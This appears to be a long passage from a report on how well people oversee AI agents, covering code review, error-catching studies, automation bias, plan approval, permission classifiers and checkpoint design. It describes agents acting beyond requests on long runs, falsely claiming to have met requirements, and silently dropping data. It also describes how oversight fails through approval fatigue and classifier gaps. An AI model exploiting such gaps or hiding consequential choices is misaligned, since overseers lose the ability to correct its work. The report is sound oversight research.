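A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because that change caused trouble. If weaker review had let many more faults through, reverts would probably have become more common. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. The researchers also describe the share of pull requests that developers merged as roughly flat, although it gradually fell from 91% to 85%. They conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, which seems right, though limited.

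This doesn't show that review remained effective. Developers revert a change only after someone notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides that undoing it is the best remedy. Often they write a fix instead. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times with AI use, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests of all kinds. The researchers didn't have the company's records of reported faults, so they could not tell whether the extra fixes were for old code or new.

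Developers were more likely to open a bug fix in the same project within 7 or 14 days of merging AI-written code. But they were also more likely, by almost exactly as much, to open a pull request for a new feature, so they may have been busier overall. This measure also misses any fix that a colleague made or that came later.

Many faults would never lead to a revert. Hard-to-read code can run for years, and nobody had an obvious reason to undo the changes in *Merged, Not Measured* that didn't measurably improve speed. The merge rate is even less informative, because it depends on how strict the reviewers are.

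A more favourable explanation is that the human reviews the company gave up had not been catching many serious faults. The automated reviews may also have caught some of what people would have found. Flat revert rates fit these explanations as well as they fit a build-up of hidden faults. Much hard-to-check work doesn't even have a revert rate. If the survey report is wrong, no program crashes, and the department may fund the training programme for years before anyone looks at the data again.

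Evidence from open-source projects is mixed on whether people review less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people account for much of it. Human comments per thousand lines of code also fell.

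*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by people working with AI were closed without an explicit review. Contributors who owned little of the code had their pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than a project's core members did. But in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of the five agents studied drew more comments than human ones, although projects merged these agents' pull requests faster on average. Comments are an uncertain sign of human attention, since bots wrote about half of them at the company He and colleagues studied, and the researchers had to exclude those from their counts.

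### From more code to more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every type of tool, including agents that work on their own, wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes) and opened 2.5 times as many pull requests, but they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases.

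The researchers attribute the shrinking gains to human work at the later stages, including review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, so extra code is a poor substitute for the effort of reviewing and assembling it. In their model, if the output of one stage became unlimited while human effort at the next stayed fixed, the next stage's output would rise by a factor of at most (1 − θ)^(−1/3). Here θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output grows when the earlier stage's output grows by 1%. If θ is 0.8, the limit is about 1.7. Amdahl's example allowed a fivefold gain because people could spend the time they saved on reviewing more work, whereas this calculation holds human effort at the next stage fixed.

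Review can explain only part of the shrinkage, though. The biggest drop, from 17.3 times as many lines to 2.8 times as many commits, comes before anyone opens a pull request, and may partly mean that AI tools write longer code. Release counts can also understate the increase in output, because a team that publishes a new version every month can put far more into each one without publishing more often.

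Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The extra apps may be low quality, or people may not have found them yet, and the data cannot show which. The study also leaves out most software that companies build for their own use, where download counts would not measure quality.

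## How well do people judge long agent work?

People may miss errors in an agent's work even when they have time to review it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people check an agent's work, with 12 participants in each. All the participants worked for a large technology company and were already familiar with AI agents. The agent in the studies, Magentic-UI, can browse the web and run code, and it shows its user a trace of written steps, summaries and screenshots.

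The tasks were errands and factual questions that mostly needed a few websites. They were much easier to check than a six-hour analysis, so people would probably judge longer runs less well than these results suggest.

### What people missed in a web agent's work

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once: add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant's online basket, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again, so the results reflect the joint work of person and agent. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, participants got the pizza order wrong in 1 of 9 attempts, the recipe list in 5 of 10 and the aquarium savings in 10 of 12.

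The participant whose pizza order failed had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. According to the trace, the agent had added three items. The participant believed the trace, but the basket held only two. In the aquarium task, the agent often couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it instead. This happened to six participants. Three noticed, but none of those three reached the right total.

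The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, although residents pay different prices. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent happened to ask and the other because they were watching at the right moment. The researchers didn't count this assumption as an error. Like dropping the incomplete records from the job-training survey, it was a reasonable choice that could have changed the answer but couldn't be seen in it.

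In the second study, participants reviewed finished runs and judged whether each answer was correct. They could read the full trace, and they also got one of three summaries: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a short text with links to screenshots, or a "specification". The specification was a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, with a list of the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants gave the right verdict 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. But each summary came with different tasks, and some tasks may have been easier. Participants also took longest with the specification, at nearly nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the others.

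The last study had 12 new participants and compared the ordinary trace with a new interface that connected the specification to the trace. Each person judged two correct and two wrong results with each interface and had about five minutes per result. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand but copied the agent's own claims, so a requirement got a green tick even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it.

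Participants made 48 judgements with each interface, and the number they got right rose from 35 (72.9%) with the old interface to 37 (77.1%) with the new one. The study's averages imply that both extra right verdicts concerned correct answers, which two participants had wrongly rejected with the old interface. Participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so their catch rate, the share of real faults that a reviewer finds, stayed at 54%.

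### What can 12 people show?

The researchers reported their results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual results vary. For two separate groups of results, the formula is:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s, where J = 1 − 3/(4·df − 1)

M₁ and M₂ are the averages, s is the standard deviation within the groups, and df is the number of results minus two. J corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. For example, participants who caught an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds and there were 26 results, so J is about 0.97 and g is −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

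| Measure | Old interface | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The interval for right verdicts runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, so the study doesn't show whether the interface improves accuracy. The interval for time includes zero, so the apparent saving could be chance. The rise in confidence is the most worrying result, because a reviewer who is confident in a wrong verdict has no reason to look again. But its interval only just excludes zero, and it is one of several comparisons. The result is also based on 22 missed errors from at most 12 people, so the errors are not fully independent.

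A small sample is better at showing that a problem exists than at measuring how common it is. If 10 of 12 attempts fail, the true failure rate for similar people on the same task probably lies between 52% and 98%, and even the lower figure is high. But the researchers designed the tasks to make the agent fail sometimes, so the result is weak evidence of how often people miss errors in everyday work.

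### Why a wrong answer looks right

Participants in the second study often accepted a wrong answer because the agent had approached the task sensibly, and six of the 12 gave this kind of reason. But a sensible plan is weak evidence that the answer is right, because the agent can carry out one of the steps badly. In the recipe task, it usually found the right website but didn't scroll down to the section on appetizers. The flowchart showed which steps the agent had taken but little about how it had carried them out, which may be why people did worst with it. In the job-training survey, a flowchart would show the agent loading the data, cleaning it, comparing two groups and writing a report, which are the same steps a careful analyst would take.

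People also tend to check what is easy to check. Nine participants in the last study checked things like the arithmetic, but participants often missed errors elsewhere. Checking the arithmetic does not catch a saving that is wrong because the ticket price was only an estimate.

Good writing can have a similar effect. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent language makes people accept wrong advice more readily, but none of the studies it covers tested this directly.

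Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before forming their own. Reviewers of a finished report nearly always see its conclusion first. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. It depends on trust in the machine, while anchoring can also happen with a colleague's opinion.

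*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how strong this trust can be. They asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The radiologists saw each image and could disagree with the suggestion. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The product didn't exist, and the researchers chose which suggestions would be wrong, so the figures for a real tool could be quite different.

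Fatigue makes all of this worse. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve step after step stop paying attention to what they approve. Nine participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study complained that the trace was too long, repetitive or hard to follow. Those sessions lasted only an hour, and someone who reviews several runs a day would probably tire more.

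A reviewer also doesn't know when to stop. There is no last test to run, and a report on hard-to-check work always contains another assumption to question. Some participants in the second study believed they had checked everything but had missed relevant information. In the last study, one participant said they could check particular facts but not whether the agent's search had been complete. Omissions are hard to catch because the reviewer has to think of something the report doesn't mention.

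Reviewers may not have a fixed idea of the right answer. Three participants noticed that the aquarium's prices changed from day to day. One wanted an average, another wanted the highest price, and the third wanted only weekend prices. One of the three also saw that the agent had found five of the six tuna recipes and decided that five was probably good enough. Some apparent failures of review are therefore choices about how much accuracy the task needs.

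### When professionals check AI advice

Researchers can use cases with a known diagnosis to test how well doctors judge an AI's advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct advice made them far more likely to decide correctly, but wrong advice lowered their accuracy below its usual level. The review also reports that people defer to an AI system more as its output becomes harder to verify. If that holds for agents, people will defer to them most on work that tests cannot check.

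Training does not remove the problem. In the randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors trained in AI could consult a language model's advice if they wished. The advice contained errors for one group but not for the control group. According to AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the control group and about 14 percentage points lower in the other. Because both groups had AI advice, the difference measures the harm done by the errors. It does not show whether the doctors would have done better without AI, although the newsletter presents it as the effect of using AI.

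In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions helped less-experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of the gain, and having the model reason for longer did not restore it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior doctors and non-specialists also agree with wrong AI advice more often. The people with the most to gain from an AI system may therefore be the least able to tell when it is wrong.

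Doctors can also trust AI too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) had 50 doctors work through written cases, and half of the doctors used a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without, which is not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it, so the doctors who had it made little use of its better performance. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that a later trial of GPT-4 found a modest improvement, so the result may depend on how doctors and the model exchange information.

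### Are people and AI better together?

These mixed results fit a wider pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the two together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07).

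The human–AI combinations did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), although Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favour studies with such gains, which may have inflated the figure. On average, adding AI helped the people, but letting the better of the two work alone would have helped more. People sometimes misreport this result, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do when they cite it as showing that human–AI teams do worse "than either alone".

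The combination did worse when people had to choose between fixed options (−0.27) and slightly better when they had to create something, such as a text or an image (0.19). The gain could be due to chance, since only 34 of the results came from creative tasks, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Accepting or rejecting an agent's report is a choice between fixed options, so the combination may also do worse at review. Rewriting part of the report is closer to a creative task.

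Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered even more. When people were better, the combination outperformed people alone (effect size 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). One experiment used the same setup for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people scored 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's explanation or its confidence made no significant difference on average.

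If this pattern holds for agents, a human reviewer will add less to average accuracy as agents improve, and may start to lower it by rejecting good work. It may not hold, because the results varied widely, nearly all the systems gave advice on single decisions, and the experiments are older than today's agents. Average accuracy can also be the wrong measure. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person may be worth including if they prevent a few very serious errors, even if they slightly lower the average.

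### Do people notice whether AI is helping?

Someone who delegates work has to judge whether it will save more time than they spend on instructions, review and repairs. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this judgement for METR in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers with an average of five years' experience on their projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks averaging two hours each, and for nearly every task a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI tools.

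The developers' tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without, where 1 is a perfect correlation), so they could tell which tasks would take longer, but they could not tell whether AI saved time. One likely reason is that nobody does the same task both with and without AI, so developers can't compare the two times directly. The trial provides less evidence about missed faults. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, most reported making major changes to its code, and the quality of their pull requests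 was similar with and without AI, so they seem to have reviewed the code well even though they misjudged how AI affected the time they spent.

The slowdown is out of date. In a newer experiment that began in August 2025, METR (2026) found that AI cut task time by 18% for 10 of the original developers (the interval runs from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for 47 new developers (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for that reason, so the experiment probably missed the cases where AI helps most. METR had also lowered the pay, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to record their time. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up now, but it can't say by how much.

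Without a reliable experiment, researchers rely more on self-reports. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much more valuable their work had become, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Because these two had made extreme claims, their errors do not show how far off typical respondents are.

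Doctors' experience with AI-drafted replies to patients is similar. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that many doctors felt the drafts made their work less burdensome, but the measured time savings were inconsistent. Editing a draft may be less tiring than writing a reply, even if it takes as long.

### Where human review works well

There is also good evidence that human review can work. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations, reports that human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Such notes are short, and clinicians in a simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. A doctor who was in the room can also compare the note with what the patient said. Even so, *For the record* finds that omissions may be particularly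 hard to spot.

Expertise helps too. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than their colleagues, and people improved the AI's accuracy most on the birds, which they were good at identifying. The maintainers in METR's study of SWE-bench Verified knew their projects well and rejected about half of the patches that had passed the tests. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* describes a Harvard Business School study in which 78 people used AI for work outside their own field. AI helped them all equally with ideas, but those whose skills were far from the field carried out the work 13% worse than experts in it.

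None of these conditions is enough alone. The radiologists were experts judging short items, the mammograms, with direct access to the evidence, but even the most experienced were wrong more than half the time when the AI was wrong. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that experts rely too much on AI when a task lies slightly outside their field, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. In the last of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, participants could search the web freely and many redid the task themselves, but they still missed 22 of 48 wrong answers.

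Access to the facts helps only if the reviewer knows which facts to look for. The official who commissioned the job-training analysis has the original survey files and could find the missing answers in them. Without statistical training, though, the official would probably not see what is wrong with the comparison group.

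## What should people settle before a run, and when should they step in?

If the agent had to show its comparison group before using it, the official might not have to find the fault in a finished report. People can influence a run before it starts and while it is under way, when a wrong choice is still easy to change. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers about how they do this. All used coding agents at work at least once a week, and 12 worked for Microsoft, as the researchers did.

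### What developers do now

The developers described four kinds of oversight. Before handing over a task, they set limits, such as files the agent may never delete, and wrote standing instructions about the project. They also planned the work with the agent, agreeing on a design and splitting the task into pieces small enough to test separately. One developer sometimes wrote the most important lines of code himself when the agent's plan repeatedly failed to address the main problem. During the run, they could watch the agent's log and stop the agent, and afterwards they reviewed the result. These four categories partly reflect the interview questions, which asked what people did before, during and after a run.

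Few of the developers interviewed watched the agent work. Most of the tasks they gave it were small, and one developer said they typically took between a few dozen seconds and a minute. The longest runs anyone mentioned took 20 to 25 minutes, so the interviews offer little evidence about how people would oversee a six-hour run. They do suggest that stepping in gets harder as a run goes on. One developer found that after 30 minutes to an hour an agent began doing things nobody had asked for. Another found that correcting an agent mid-run rarely got it back on track, so he stopped it, rewrote the instructions and started again.

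For the review afterwards, the developers relied on four shortcuts:

- They judged the work by the agent's plan, assuming that the agent had followed it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output and the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. One developer released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier.

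One developer also gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

Dhanorkar and colleagues call these shortcuts necessary adaptations, because nobody can check everything an agent does. Their view is reasonable for a one-minute task in code the developer knows. In the job-training survey, though, each shortcut would lead the official to accept the report, because the plan was sensible, the scripts ran, the tables look tidy, and the official doesn't know enough statistics to object.

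### What to fix before the agent starts

The official could have settled several things in writing before the run.

| What to settle | In the survey analysis |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The department must decide whether to keep funding the programme, so it needs to know what participants would have earned without it |
| Acceptance criteria | The report accounts for all 2,000 people and shows how the result changes under other reasonable choices |
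| Forbidden shortcuts | Leaving people out, or filling gaps with estimates, without reporting it |
| Budget | Six hours and a fixed sum of money, after which the agent stops and hands over what it has |
| What must stay reversible | The agent works on a copy of the files and sends nothing outside the department |
| What the agent must report | Every choice that changed who or what it counted, with the main alternative |

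To test automatically for the missing answers, the official would have had to think of that problem first. The requirement to account for all 2,000 people applies to almost any survey, and it would have revealed the 400 missing people even if the official had not anticipated the problem. It would not have shown that the comparison group was a bad one, since the agent could account for everybody and still compare the wrong people.

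Data on why runs stop show what people tend to leave unsettled. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sorted 500,000 interruptions by users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and 500,000 turns that ended without an interruption. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops. In 32% of the interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a budget would sometimes have caught without anyone watching. When Claude stopped by itself, it was clarifying a vague or incomplete request in 13% of cases and asking for passwords or access in 12%. A better briefing could have prevented some of these stops. The percentages are approximate because a Claude model did the sorting.

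Software can enforce the budget and the protected files in such a briefing, because a program can cut off spending or refuse to overwrite the original data, but it can't enforce a fair comparison. One of the developers in the interviews said that an agent sometimes follows instructions and sometimes goes off on a tangent. To avoid relying on the agent to stay within the limits, *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes writing down the permitted behaviour as a "behavioral envelope" that separate software enforces. The proposal is a design with a prototype and doesn't show how well such limits work in practice.

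A longer briefing also takes longer to write. The developers often didn't know how much detail an agent needed, or when explaining the task would take more effort than doing it. In the earlier example of an eight-hour task with a 20-hour loss from a missed fault, delegating saved about two and a half hours when the instructions took half an hour to write. If writing them took three hours, the saving would disappear, unless the better instructions also made the result more reliable.

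### Why the criteria keep changing

Even with unlimited time, a person probably couldn't write all the acceptance criteria in advance. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals set up automatic checks for a language model's output. The standard task was to extract the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. Participants could choose criteria for a good answer, grade answers as good or bad, and see how well the checks matched their grades.

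Participants' criteria changed as they graded, which the researchers call "criteria drift". Some participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad answer, and others reinterpreted the ones they had. Two participants at first failed any answer that included a word that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing more answers, both wanted to require only that most of the words be proper nouns. Another found that a rule about hashtags didn't settle whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet contained "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

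Shankar and colleagues conclude that people can't fully determine their criteria before they judge the output. A study with nine participants and one main task can't prove that, but the explanation is convincing. People write criteria for the cases they imagine, and the output contains others. This problem should matter more for a long report than for a list of names, because a report can surprise its reader in more ways.

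One remedy is to look at some output early. A participant suggested making everyone look at 20 examples before choosing any criteria. The official could ask for one finished table and a page of draft text before the agent produces the rest. This won't end the drift, since the two participants who graded answers first also kept refining their criteria, but some of the changes will come earlier, when less work has to be redone.

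Criteria can also drift for bad reasons. When the two participants changed "all" to "most", they may have realised that their rule was too strict, or they may have lowered their standards to fit what the model could do. The study doesn't show which happened. The danger is greater when the person has already seen the answer and likes it. An official who hopes the programme works could look at the £200 gain and decide that the missing answers don't matter much. People can safely wait for a draft before changing the layout or the level of detail, but it is safer to change who is counted and what counts as earnings before anyone knows the result. If those changes have to come later, the report should mention them.

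### Approving every action, or the plan

If the criteria are incomplete, somebody has to make decisions during the run. There are five common ways to arrange this, and they would have given the official very different chances of finding the 400 missing people.

| Arrangement | When the official would find the missing people |
|---|---|
| Approving every action | If they understood one line of code among many routine requests |
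| Approving a plan | If the plan spelled out what "clean the data" meant |
| Fixed checkpoints | If one came after the cleaning and the agent had to report its counts |
| Questions from the agent | If the agent treated the missing answers as something to ask about |
| Free interruption | If they happened to be watching at the right moment |

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that approving every action makes long runs impractical, because nobody can start a large task and walk away if every command needs permission. This approach is also less strict than it seems, because people pay little attention to the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for single actions. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched off the requests or told the program to stop asking about shell commands (text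 commands to the computer).

Most of the requests behind a 97% approval rate were probably harmless, so the rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic has better evidence from an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. At one point in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had seen 50 or more requests. This drop fits the "approval fatigue" that Mitchell and colleagues describe.

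Auto mode replaces most of the requests with a classifier, an automated check that blocks actions that seem destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). People refused only six of the commands it allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

Anthropic is describing its own product here, and it benefits when customers let agents run for longer. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may be more careful when their own files are at risk. Anthropic also reports that, among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker still, because users chose the mode themselves and a model graded the harm. Willison, a software developer and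 blogger, accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Even a perfect classifier of this kind would let an agent drop incomplete records from a working copy of the survey, because it would only block harmful actions and this one does no damage. Auto mode may spare the official dozens of requests to open files, but the official still has to use the time saved to review the choices that affect the answer.

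People seem much more willing to object to a plan than to a single action. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, 13 times the rate for single actions. Part of the difference must come from the plans themselves, because a plan contains many choices and users may reject it to ask for a change. The figure also doesn't show that people reject the right plans. Still, a plan describes the whole task in ordinary language, so a person can compare it with what they wanted, which is hard to do with a single command.

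A plan leaves out much of what the agent will decide. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using a Claude model to list the meaningful decisions in each. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do and what counts as finished) but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as what code to write. This division is usually sensible. But dropping incomplete records looks like an execution decision, just a line of code under "clean the data", even though it determines whom the result describes. If the official approves the plan and later judges the report by it, as the developers did with their code, neither check will catch the exclusion.

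How much a person gains from discussing a plan also depends on what they know. In the same study, sessions in which the user seemed to be a novice at the task succeeded, with evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users with intermediate knowledge or more. The relevant knowledge was about the task, not necessarily about programming, which is encouraging for an official who knows the training programme well. But the comparison is somewhat circular, because the model rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make its user look less expert.

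### Waiting for questions, or interrupting

Experienced users let an agent run without manual approval more often, but they also interrupt it more often. In Anthropic's autonomy study, people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from about 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when there is a reason to.

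That may be right, but the rise in interruptions is weak evidence that people watch closely. The Decoder, a technology news site, read the same figures as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Turns may also get longer once nobody has to approve each action, which gives users more time to interrupt. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that its default settings at the time pushed new users towards approving each action. Nearly all the data come from software work, which is easier to test and review than most other work.

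The turns were also short. Half lasted less than about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes by January 2026. A person can watch an agent for 45 seconds, but watching one for six hours would mean giving up other work, and many people now run several agents at once. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026 the heaviest 1% of the company's own users regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day. If all of that ran within an eight-hour day, each of them would have to watch seven or eight agents at the same time.

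An agent can ask questions even when no one is watching it. Anthropic found that Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that on complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted. In 35% of the cases where Claude stopped by itself, it did so to offer the user a choice between approaches, which is what the official needed. In the web-agent study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, two participants noticed the assumption about where the family lived, one of them because the agent happened to ask.

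The agent decides which choices are worth asking about. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Dropping incomplete records, for example, is so common in data analysis that an agent could easily do it without asking. The agent's questions are a useful addition to a person's own list of decisions, but they cannot replace it, because the agent won't ask about a choice it treats as routine.

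Long tasks still seem to need people during the run. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that, over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of its researchers' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

The figure comes from what OpenAI calls an "agentic classifier", an AI system that judged whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. Excluding those tasks makes the success rates more reliable, but it probably also removes much of the work that is hardest to check, because that work is most likely to have uncertain outcomes. When researchers intervened, they may have corrected a serious mistake or just added a preference that the agent didn't need. The figure therefore shows that people stepped in,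 but not how many tasks would have failed if they hadn't.

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, given earlier, is based on running time and does not depend on the classifier. It amounts to 24.8 hours of agent time for every eight hours of human work, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains. An average researcher who spent the whole workday watching one agent at a time would see only about a third of that agent time.

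### Three checkpoints in the survey analysis

Luo and Leon-Garcia describe checkpoints as points where the work pauses until a person gives permission, clarification or other input. A fixed checkpoint pauses the work even if the agent hasn't noticed a problem and the person isn't watching. None of the studies above measured how well fixed checkpoints work on runs of several hours, so the case for them rests on the weaknesses of the alternatives and a simple cost calculation.

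Let p be the chance that the agent has made a wrong choice by the time it reaches the checkpoint, and d the chance that the person catches it there. Let S be the hours of people's time that the wrong choice would otherwise cost later, and c the hours that the checkpoint takes. The checkpoint is worth having if

p · d · S > c

If p is 0.3, d is 0.6 and the checkpoint takes 15 minutes, S has to be more than about 1.4 hours to justify the pause. A bad choice of chart colours takes only a few minutes to fix, so it doesn't meet that threshold. The best times for checkpoints are just after the agent has gathered what a person needs to make an important decision and just before a lot of other work starts to depend on that decision.

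In the six-hour analysis, the agent could first stop after about half an hour, when it has read the files but calculated nothing. It would list the possible comparison groups, with what the survey shows about each group's work history, and the possible definitions of earnings. The official can contribute without knowing statistics, because they know that people often join the programme after losing a job and that many of its graduates become self-employed, which the agent may not know. If the comparison group is wrong, the remaining five and a half hours of work are wrong too, and the official has to review a second report. That review alone would take the hour and a half assumed earlier, slightly more than the 1.4 hours needed. A better comparison group, such as people who applied but didn't get a place, might also require data that the department takes weeks to obtain, so it helps to find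 out on the first morning.

A checkpoint after two hours, when the agent has prepared the data but not yet compared the two groups' earnings, would let the official decide how to handle the missing answers. The agent would show how many people remain at each stage and propose what to do about the rest. The official would see that 300 of the 1,000 participants gave no earnings, compared with 100 of the 1,000 non-participants, and could ask why the numbers differ so much. They may need a statistician to choose the remedy, but answering that one question would take a statistician much less time than reviewing a whole report. A wrong choice at this stage would waste four hours of the agent's work if somebody found it at the end. More probably nobody would find it, and the department would base its decision on the wrong result. Deciding before seeing any result also prevents the official from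 choosing the method that gives the answer they hoped for.

The last checkpoint would come after five hours, when the agent has finished the calculations but not written the report. The agent would show the main result, how it changes under the alternatives, and the conclusion it intends to draw. This checkpoint matters because the department may fund the programme for years based on one sentence in the summary. It would save little of the agent's time, since the agent could rewrite the text in an hour.

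These three pauses would take the official about 45 minutes, as long as approving 180 separate actions at 15 seconds each, and would probably reveal more. Adding checkpoints would not necessarily help, because people might start to approve them without careful review, as the testers did with permission requests. The pauses also delay the run whenever the official is busy. To limit the delay, the agent could continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, such as checking the files for duplicate records. It could also list the options before giving its recommendation, since people tend to agree with a machine's choice once they have seen it.

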